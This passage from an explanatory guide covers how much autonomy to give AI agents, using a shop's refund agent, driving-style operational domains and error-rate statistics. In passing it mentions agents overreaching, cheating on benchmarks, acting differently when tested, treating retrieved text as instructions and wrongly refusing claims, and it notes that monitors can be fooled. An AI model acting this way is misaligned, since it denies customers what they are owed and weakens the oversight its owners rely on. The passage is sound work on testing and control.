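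People should decide the few remaining cases, which depend on something the check can't measure, such as whether the shop wants to keep a difficult customer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that actions that are harder to repair deserve more evidence and independent review beforehand. A clerk reviewing a $2,000 refund should therefore see perhaps 20 such claims a day, have the relevant records on the screen, and lose nothing by refusing. A clerk with a target of 200 approvals an hour would add delay and very little safety.

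Where possible, people should approve plans instead of single steps. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty and the agent proposes refunding 300 buyers $40 each. A clerk who has to approve each refund separately will soon stop reading the prompts. The agent should instead submit one plan with the list of orders and the $12,000 total, which the clerk can check against the supplier's recall notice. The payment system can then limit the agent to those orders and that total.

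## Operational design domains: the conditions an agent is approved for

The shop's payment limit and its confirmation gate both depend only on the size of the refund. A $40 refund for a gift card, requested in Portuguese, passes even if the shop has tested the agent only on English messages about household goods. An operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, fills this gap by stating the conditions an automated system was designed and approved for.

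### How a domain works in driving

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the six driving levels, defines an ODD as the operating conditions a driving system was specifically designed for. These can include places, weather, times of day, and features of the road or traffic. One example is a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so the second vehicle is outside its ODD on a public road at noon or on the base at midnight.

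A domain in this sense records only what the makers intended, and they may have set its limits partly for business reasons. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, also requires developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't show that it is safe enough within the conditions, they may have to narrow them. This makes the domain a version of the competence rule, because it covers only the conditions in which developers have shown the vehicle to be safe enough.

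Detection has to tolerate brief lapses in the required conditions. In another of SAE International's examples, a highway system needs visible lane lines but can drive through a short stretch of faded ones by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

A system can also fail to notice that conditions have changed. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine incidents.

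According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator has raised concerns but has not made a final finding of a defect, and it was still requesting information in July. The software is also a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and SAE International expects only level 3 and 4 systems to enforce their own domains. But the incidents show why detection is difficult. The software relies only on cameras to view the road, so glare that makes driving unsafe may also make the problem harder to detect. An AI agent that misreads a message could likewise misjudge whether it should be handling that message at all.

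The fallback is what happens after detection. Depending on the level of automation, either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop, such as on the shoulder or in its lane, called a "minimal risk condition". SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that can do one can't necessarily do the other, so developers need to test the fallback too.

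### Why a level means little without a domain

Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course with barriers that keep everything else out. A car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather at level 3 needs far more ability, despite its lower level. SAE International therefore says that an accurate description of any system from level 1 to level 4 must give both its level and its domain.

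An AI agent's autonomy level alone doesn't show how competent it is, because the agent may be approved for only a narrow task. A shop could run an agent at L5, with nobody able to correct it, if all it did was refund postage on one product. Another shop's L3 agent might settle disputed claims in a dozen languages and be much more competent, despite its lower level.

Yue's agent had the same level of autonomy in the test inbox and the real one, but the real inbox was probably outside the domain that the weeks of testing covered. If the domain had included the condition "the whole session fits in the context window", an ordinary program could have measured the session's length and stopped the agent before it compacted the session's record.

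### From cars to AI systems in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was the first detailed proposal to extend operational design domains beyond driving. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine an AI system's general properties without specifying where people will use it. This makes the risk of a general-purpose model impossible to assess, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

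Khlaaf's template for an AI domain has five categories:

- the application, such as law or human health
- the people involved, including what any human reviewer is there to do
- the "vector", meaning the parts of the system through which harm could arise or spread, such as its training data or its interfaces
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data and money

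The proposal works well as a checklist for finding hazards before deployment. It is less useful once the system is running, because most of its categories describe what could go wrong or who could be harmed, and software can't check an incoming request against them. It covers how to state the boundary, but does little to specify how to detect that the system has left it or what should happen then.

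### The agent operational envelope

A proposal specifically for AI agents followed in June 2026. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), Tuan and Sanyal define an "agent operational envelope" with five elements and illustrate it with an agent that does compliance work at a financial company.

| Element | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious transactions, file reports and escalate, but not approve loans or make trades |
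| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never tell customers that the company has reported them |
| Governance constraints (Γ) | Regulations that limit its decisions | US rules on financial crime |
| Autonomy level (Λ) | How independently it may act | Acts alone within its limits and escalates when its confidence is low |

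To check a run, a program goes through the record one step at a time. The run complies only if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subjects are within Σ, every property in Φ holds and the step satisfies every rule in Γ.

The definition includes the autonomy level, but this test doesn't cover it. An agent that is supposed to escalate when unsure could decide every case alone and still pass, unless one of the other elements forbade that.

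The envelope also covers more than a driving domain, since it includes permissions and autonomy, but it can still miss conditions that matter. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in a trial run. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test then revealed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Sanctions screening was the agent's job, so a scope defined by subject would have included both cases. A condition on the data, such as "names in a form the matching rule has been tested on", would have been more likely to exclude them.

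### Domains for financial agents

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues define a domain by its use case, data, scope of operations, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. They keep it separate from the agent's autonomy, its permitted actions and the controls around it. They list 52 candidate use cases, from handling complaints to rebalancing portfolios, and expect the list to grow. Each use case can cover different customers, data and countries, so even three customer groups and two countries would turn the 52 use cases into 312 domains.

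They also require the agent to halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies, when it meets a request, resource or situation outside its assessed domain. For example, an agent approved for market research should refuse to handle margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money). If an agent carries on after leaving its domain, the claim that it is reliable has failed, however good its work was.

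One of their examples shows how hard this duty can be. An agent reviews alerts about retail customers who may be splitting up transactions to avoid reporting rules or moving money unusually fast. Terrorist financing and sanctions evasion are outside its domain. But to exclude an alert that involves terrorist financing, the agent has to recognize terrorist financing, and nobody has tested whether it can. When a boundary depends on what a case means, detecting it takes some of the same competence as handling the case. A car, by contrast, can use a thermometer to detect that the road may be icy, even if it can't drive on ice.

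### A domain for the refund agent

The shop should therefore define as much of its domain as possible by facts that a simple program can look up. The domain for refunds that the agent pays alone might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Private buyers in the US with no more than two refunds in the past year | Order records |
| Languages | English | Language-detection software |
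| Amounts | Up to $125 in total for one order | Payment system |
| Products | Household goods that the shop sent in one shipment | Order records |
| Data sources | The order, the current refund policy and the customer's messages, without links or attachments | Software that filters what the agent receives |
| Volume | Up to 100 requests an hour and 1,100 a day | Counter |
| Length | A new record for each request, filling at most half the context window | Counter |
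| Exclusions | No injury or fire, legal threat, dispute with the card company or request for a different card | A separate AI model that reads the message |
| Fallback | Pay nothing, save the facts, pass the claim to a clerk and tell the customer that a person will reply | Weekly test claims |

Each line should match what the shop has tested. If its 3,000 test claims were all in English, the domain should cover only English, even though the model can probably read Portuguese well. A missing line is also a risk. Hawkins warns that developers may never examine a condition the domain leaves out, and that no published list of driving conditions is guaranteed to be complete. He suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where experience shows it matters. Few shops, for example, would have included the limit on length before Yue's accident.

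The fallback works only if somebody can take over. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and gain competent control, and how much information they receive. They also note that an agent that stops itself safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person. A clerk who takes over a claim should see the order, the customer's message and the condition that failed, so they don't have to start the work over.

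The shop also needs enough clerks. Suppose a faulty batch of kettles brings in 3,000 claims in one day. The agent may handle 1,100, which leaves 1,900 for the clerks, or more than 63 hours of work at two minutes each. Most of those customers will have to wait, so the message they get shouldn't promise a same-day reply. Waiting is a reasonable safe state for a refund, though not for urgent security work.

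### Where the driving analogy fails

Developers can describe most driving conditions in advance. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, sets out a common classification and format for recording them. Rain is also the same kind of condition in every city, and nobody deliberately disguises it. An AI agent's conditions are harder to list, and some of the people it deals with may want it to act outside the ones it is approved for.

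*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and examines what each assumes about the system under test. It concludes that roads, speeds and weather can largely be stated in advance, but that the space in which a military command agent operates "resists comparable specification".

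One reason is that similar actions can have very different consequences. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes to reassign two units. The first is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The second is protecting the main force, and reassigning it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and tests a single example could easily pick the harmless one. The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a $40 claim for a cracked kettle and a $40 claim for a kettle that burned someone involve the same amount, product and refund policy.

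Another reason is that the agent chooses some of its own inputs. It may retrieve a document that no tester has seen, and it can treat the text as instructions as well as information. Checking the text's format and length doesn't establish that it is safe to read.

The agent itself can also change. Its developers may add tools, and an agent that keeps a memory can behave differently next month even if nobody updates its software. Hsu and colleagues mention a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools and lets teams continually create and modify their own agents. They describe such a platform's domain as open by construction. They propose giving each agent its own domain and using software to enforce a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, instead of trying to define a domain for the whole platform.

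These difficulties are serious, but they don't affect every agent equally. The military argument is based mostly on reasoning about how agents work, and Richard and colleagues say they did no empirical testing. They also chose an unusually hard setting, where an enemy tries to deceive the system and the agent may have to combine many kinds of information. The refund agent reads open-ended text, but it has only a few tools and makes only one kind of decision. It can also start each request without any memory of the last one.

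### What a narrow domain still makes possible

Richard and colleagues think narrow safety claims can still be supported. Nobody can show that an agent is safe for "military command", but testers might support a claim about an agent that only advises on one kind of planning under stated assumptions. They would sample cases from the declared space and report how much of it the tests covered. The methods for doing this are still immature, but coverage couldn't be measured at all without a declared space.

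The shop can list the kinds of messages inside its domain and treat everything else as outside, just as a good permission system denies any access that nobody has granted. A message in a language nobody anticipated then goes to a clerk.

Declaring a domain also helps testers decide what to test. For rules with a numerical limit, Tuan and Sanyal generate tests just above and just below it. The shop could try claims for $124.99 and $125.01, or send a request that almost fills the permitted length. But the tests may not cover the whole domain. In their pilot study, tests generated from a formal description of each industry's concepts and rules covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented types of user. The formal method's advantage over simply asking a model to write tests was no longer statistically significant after a correction.

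Attackers are a problem mainly for conditions that depend on what the customer writes. A dishonest customer can leave out a fact or invent one, but can't change the order date in the shop's database. The exclusion for injuries should work fairly well, because someone with a burned hand wants the shop to know. An exclusion for "suspected fraud" would work badly if the agent had to judge it from the message, so the shop's domain uses the number of past refunds instead.

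### Can an agent tell when it has left its domain?

Hsu and colleagues make boundary detection a condition of approval in both of their worked examples, but they don't specify a passing score or report any results. Related evidence suggests that agents shouldn't be the only judges of their own boundaries. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that overreached usually asked the user too late or not at all. At the Vietnamese bank, the simulated test, not the agent, revealed the fault. Tuan and Sanyal also cite a benchmark of 750 tasks for AI systems that control physical machines, in which the best system rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. That result concerns refusing dangerous tasks, which is related to recognizing unfamiliar cases but distinct from it.

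Separate checks have done better. The AI reviewer in Yan's small simulation identified every overreaching action. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which monitors that learned an agent's normal behavior detected several kinds of anomaly, including drift from its goal, faster than fixed thresholds did. They also cite evidence that an AI judge's false-positive rate rose by as much as 90% when researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but left its actions the same. That is a reason to keep the agent's explanations from the boundary check, as auto mode does.

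The shop can measure detection by adding invented claims from outside the domain to the agent's queue. It needs to count how many of those claims the system catches and how many ordinary claims it holds by mistake. Suppose that 30 of the 980 small requests each day are outside the domain in a way that only someone reading the message would notice, and that the agent gets 30% of those wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. With no detection, the agent makes about 18.5 errors a day, nearly half of them on those 30 requests. If the check catches 90% of those requests, errors fall to about 10.4 a day.

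If the check also holds 2% of the ordinary requests by mistake, the clerks receive 46 extra claims a day. The review and delay cost $3 per claim, or $138 a day. If the clerks decide the 27 real exceptions correctly, the shop avoids about eight bad refunds worth $324, and a clerk sees the message about the burned hand.

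## What counts as demonstrated competence

The shop's domain should include only conditions it has tested, but that rule doesn't settle how many claims the shop has to test or what a good result would prove. If a vendor's refund agent scores 99% on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), that average is weak evidence for letting the agent pay customers unsupervised. It doesn't show which claims the agent gets wrong or how much those errors cost, and the benchmark's tasks may be nothing like the shop's.

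Models with excellent scores can still do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures only capability. Showing reliability also requires a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence that applies to those conditions. The definition of failure should include wrongful refusals as well as wrong payments and overreach, or an agent that refuses every valid claim will have a perfect record. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognizes that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent that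 passed every claim to a person would then look perfect, so the shop should also record how many claims reach the clerks.

### How many error-free trials are enough

If an agent errs on 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The refund agent takes only four turns per claim, so the same error rate per turn would give it a 96% chance of completing a claim without an error. To complete 99% of 100-step jobs without an error, an agent could err on only about one step in 10,000. Real agents sometimes repair their own errors, and sometimes an early error causes later ones, so it is safer to count failures over whole jobs than to calculate them from the error rate per step.

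Suppose the agent handles n claims without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, or 1% after 300 error-free claims and 0.1% after 3,000. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The refund agent needs an error rate below one in 1,600 before it can sensibly pay $2,000 refunds on its own. The shop gets about 20 such claims a day, so a trial to confirm that rate would take most of a year even if the agent made no errors.

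| Errors in the trial | Upper bound on the error rate | Claims needed for "under 1%" | Claims needed for "under 1 in 1,600" | Days at 20 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 4,800 | 240 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 7,600 | 380 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 10,100 | 505 |

A zero-error trial can also reject a good agent. An agent that averages one error in 16,000 claims is ten times better than the shop needs, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in a 4,800-claim trial.

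The shop should fix the size of the trial in advance. If it restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get the result it wants. At 1,000 claims a day, an agent that gets 2% of them wrong will take about three weeks, on average, to get 300 in a row right.

The same caution applies to the shop's existing record of 30 errors in 3,000 claims. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, review becomes worthwhile for refunds above about $90 instead of $125.

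These bounds assume that somebody notices every error. If the clerks who check the trial catch 80% of errors, 300 claims with no detected errors support an upper bound of only 1.25% on the error rate. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the upper bound is above 7%.

The bounds also assume independent trials. Richard and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents, because each step affects the next, and correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is. For example, an agent's record on 300 claims about one faulty batch of kettles is weak evidence of how well it would handle claims about toasters. Repeating a task also doesn't count as testing a new one. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Even a perfect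 result on 26 tasks would support only an error rate under about 11% for tasks of that kind. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys.

### Errors too rare to find by testing

Engineers who work on self-driving cars met this problem on a much larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Smith (2018) quotes one of the main results in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Crashes in the US kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about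 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. Estimating the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the report found that measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

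An AI agent can work through test cases much faster than a car can drive, so the time needed to run the tests isn't the main obstacle. Suppose the shop wants to show that, for every 100,000 claims of any kind, the agent mishandles fewer than one in which a product has injured someone or started a fire. It would need 300,000 realistic claims, and a clerk who spent two minutes checking each answer would need 10,000 hours.

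The shop needs fewer tests if it knows what the dangerous cases look like. Suppose one claim in 1,000 mentions an injury or a fire. The shop could write 300 such messages and test the agent on them. If the agent passes every one to a clerk, that supports a miss rate under 1% on these messages, and therefore under one in 100,000 claims overall. Pan and colleagues recommend adapting accelerated testing, in which engineers raise the stress on a system so that rare failures appear sooner. Hostile messages and deliberately broken tools can provide that stress for an agent.

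The shortcut depends on the invented messages resembling real ones, and it can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. For severe errors of unknown cause, a clean test record will never be long enough, so the shop has to limit the possible loss by restricting the agent's permissions and making its actions reversible, or keep a person involved.

### Four dimensions of reliability

A single error rate also hides differences between agents that matter for autonomy. In a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested the 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks.

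Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does the same task. One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successes when the agent runs a task several times. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0.

Two refund agents could each be right 80% of the time. One handles eight of ten types of claim perfectly and always fails on the other two, so it scores 1 for consistency. The shop can send those two types to a clerk and let the agent do the rest. The other agent is right 80% of the time on every type, so it scores 0.36. The shop can't safely give it any group of claims. A sales demonstration could easily hide the second agent's inconsistency. In five attempts at one claim, that agent succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time, but succeeds in all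 five only 33% of the time.

Consistency was low in all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The metric is limited because an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. For changes in wording, it is measured as the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 95% of claims right when customers write "my kettle arrived cracked" and 76% when they word it differently, its score is 0.8. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many were sensitive to rephrasing, which is the reverse of what one might expect. Sensitivity to rephrasing is also the worse weakness for a shop, because customers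 often word the same request differently.

Predictability is whether people can tell when the agent is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence c from 0 to 1, and set y to 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)² across tasks. When the agent's confidence is 0.9, (c − y)² is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

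An agent can still score well on this measure when its confidence is useless for choosing which claims a clerk should see. If the refund agent reports 99% confidence on every claim and gets 99% of them right, it scores 0.99, even though its confidence is the same for the claims it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Newer models' confidence matches their average accuracy more closely than older models' did. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and in some recent models it got worse. A shop that plans to escalate claims when the agent's confidence is low should first test discrimination on its own claims.

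Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), then subtract the result from 1 to get the score. The newest models broke rules much less often on τ-bench. Mistakes with charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model, and the refund agent handles this kind of task.

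The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard constraint because including it in the average would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85, even though a shop that gives it 1,000 tasks a day would suffer ten severe violations daily.

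The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent with severe violations on 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as one with minor violations on 4%. The shop should look at the number of severe violations directly and check some by hand, because the judge was an AI model. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one kind of scaffolding for each, so it is safer for a shop to reuse the methods than to rely on the scores.

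They conclude that, in general, reliability requirements should increase with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own.

### Why a long time horizon is not a license to act alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR times people on software tasks, has each agent attempt them, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can safely work unattended.

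The same curve also gives a much shorter 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The file had no figures for several newer models.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
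| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Even 80% is far too low for most unsupervised work. A refund agent that handled 1,000 claims a day and failed on 20% of them would make 200 errors a day. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures gives a crude estimate of three to four minutes for its 99% horizon, which shows how much shorter than 17 hours the horizon can be when the work can tolerate few failures.

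An agent with a 50% success rate may still be reliable on some tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent could do the first group alone if its owner could identify those tasks in advance, but the time horizon doesn't show which ones they are.

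METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Software can only partly score refunds, since it can check an amount but not whether the shop treated a customer fairly.

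The figures have become hard to measure reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite used for that table. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the trend over time hardly changed. The way cheating is scored can change the estimates even more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Someone deciding how much autonomy to grant should use the strictest scoring, because an agent that cheats has failed in a way that matters to its owner.

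Time horizons are still useful. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same, so work that is unsafe to delegate this year may soon be safe. But the shop would still have to test the new agent on refunds.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

Most tests measure an agent working alone, but a business using one may want to know how much human help it needs to perform well enough. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure this. The tester chooses a success rate T and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it qualifies for L5, where the user only observes. If it doesn't, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4. If that isn't enough, the user also answers questions and gives advice, as at L3, and so on. The agent's level is the one with the least user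 involvement at which it reaches T.

Suppose the shop sets T at 99% for disputed claims. The agent gets 93% right alone, 97% with a clerk's approval, and 99.2% when it can also ask about the shop's preferences. It would rate L3. The shop would also learn that the agent mostly lacks information a clerk could supply, which no solo test could reveal.

The method requires a lot of testing, since an L1 agent needs five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest shortening this by starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there. Small samples are a bigger problem. On 100 claims, an agent whose true success rate is 98% has a 40% chance of scoring 99% or better in any one round, and the chance that it does so at least once rises with each additional round.

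The result also depends on the standby user, who will probably pay more attention than a clerk on a busy afternoon if they know the test is about their involvement. Approvals may therefore look more effective in the test than they are in practice. Feng and colleagues allow another AI agent to play the user, which is cheaper but even less like real use. T also counts all failures equally, so an agent could reach 99% while making its few errors on the most expensive claims. The shop could fix that by setting a separate threshold for each type of claim and a maximum loss. Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure and report no trial of it.

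### When evidence lapses or misleads

Even good evidence applies only to the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues argue that anyone who changes the model, a prompt, a tool, a policy or the workflow should record the change and retest whatever it affects. A new model version, the clearest case, may be better on average but worse at something the shop relies on, so the old count of error-free claims no longer supports the bound. The shop can quickly replay saved claims through the new version without paying anyone. But if the new version generates a question that isn't in the saved conversation, the replay can't show how the customer would have answered it.

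A new tool can invalidate evidence of an agent's competence even if the model stays the same. An agent that has never been able to edit orders has no record of editing them responsibly, and it may start using the new tool in claims it used to handle well. Feng and colleagues add that a new tool can create situations that earlier tests couldn't have covered, in which an agent ought to ask for approval.

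Some changes happen without anyone declaring them, as when an agent's memory builds up. Conventional retesting misses these changes because only a new release triggers it. Richard and colleagues suggest giving evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for it. The refund agent keeps no memory between claims, but the shop's refund policy and its supplier's software can still change without the shop retesting anything.

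The customers change too. In the earlier example, the agent errs on 5.5% of hard claims and 0.5% of the rest, and hard claims make up a tenth of the total. If the share of hard claims rises to 30% after Christmas, the average error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of claim.

Evidence can also mislead if the developer chose the tasks. Even a sincere developer may pick the cases it understands best, which are often the ones it built the agent to handle. Selective reporting can mislead too. An agent that errs on 2% of claims has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 without an error. But if the vendor runs ten such trials, there is a 76% chance that at least one will be perfect, and the vendor can show the shop only that one. The shop should therefore ask how many trials there were, and keep some test claims that the vendor has never seen.

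Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so good conduct in a test doesn't guarantee the same in real use.

### Tests, parallel trials and live records

The shop can get evidence from tests, from trials in which the agent works alongside clerks but takes no action, and from live use. Each of these sources misses different things.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
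|---|---|---|
| Tests with invented or saved claims | How the agent handles rare or dangerous cases, with known right answers | Situations the testers didn't imagine |
| Trials alongside human decisions | How the agent's choices compare with the clerks' on today's real claims | Errors that both make, and how customers react to the agent |
| Records of live use | What actually happens, including slow changes and real losses | Errors nobody reports, and conditions in which the agent isn't allowed to act |

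Tests are the only reasonable way to learn how the agent handles an injury claim or a fraud attempt before one arrives. They provide little information about how common such claims are, so the shop can get its overall error rate from a test set full of hard cases only if it weights each kind of case by how often it occurs.

In a parallel trial, the agent recommends a decision on each real claim while a clerk decides what the shop does. The clerk should decide before seeing the recommendation, or some of the agreement will come from copying. Someone should also review the disagreements to see who was wrong. If the agent errs on 1% of claims and the clerk on 2%, and they rarely err on the same ones, they will disagree on about 3%. Counting every disagreement against the agent would make its error rate look three times as high as it is. This review will miss claims that both get wrong, which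 may be the hard ones.

Some evidence about an agent can come only from live use. Richard and colleagues conclude that part of the case for an agent has to rest on such evidence, so the decision to use it is never quite final. For example, a shop's customers may learn which phrases get a refund from its agent, and a trial in which the agent can't pay refunds wouldn't reveal that. But a live record covers only what the shop already allows the agent to do. If a clerk approves each payment, the record also reflects the agent and the clerk together, so the shop has to keep the agent's original proposals to see what it would have done alone.

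Calculating an error rate from live use also requires knowing how much work the system did, and Pan and colleagues note that incident reports rarely include this. Complaints are a biased count of errors, because a customer who wrongly gets $40 seldom writes in, and one whose valid claim the agent refused may just give up. The shop can correct for this by drawing ten of the agent's decisions at random each evening, including refusals, and having a clerk redo them without seeing the agent's answers. After 30 evenings with no errors, the shop could say that the agent's error rate on that kind of claim was under 1%, provided the clerk hadn't missed any.

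## Widening autonomy in stages, and taking it back

To find out whether the agent can do work that its live records don't cover, the shop has to let it try. The shop can limit the risk by widening the agent's autonomy in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to move to the next. If the results are poor, the shop moves the agent back a stage.

### A staged procedure for refunds

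Suppose the shop has tested its agent only on English claims, so clerks handle the Spanish ones, about 50 a day at $40 each. The shop now wants the agent to take these over. Before the trial starts, the shop should write down what result would be good enough. Reviewing $40 refunds in advance pays for itself only if the agent gets more than about 3% of them wrong, so the shop needs evidence that the error rate is below that. Eight errors in 500 claims would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 2.9%.

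A shorter trial of 210 claims that allows at most two errors can support almost the same bound. But an agent that errs on 1% of claims, which is easily good enough, would fail that trial about a third of the time, compared with about 7% for the longer one. The shop has to settle the numbers before anyone sees the results, because a manager who has promised the new service by June may be tempted to excuse a ninth error.

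| Stage | What happens to each Spanish claim | What moves the agent on |
|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | The agent makes a proposal, and a clerk decides without seeing it | At most eight errors in 500 claims, and no overreach |
| Review afterward | The agent pays, and a clerk checks every decision before midnight, while the shop can still cancel | The same result on the next 500 claims |
| Sampling | The agent pays, and a clerk checks ten random decisions each evening | Nothing, since sampling continues as long as the agent works alone |

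The second stage can reveal things the first can't, such as whether customers write differently once they learn that refunds arrive within seconds. At 50 claims a day, each of the first two stages takes ten days. For $2,000 claims, the first stage alone would take about 240 days even with no errors, so the shop might reasonably leave those claims with the clerks.

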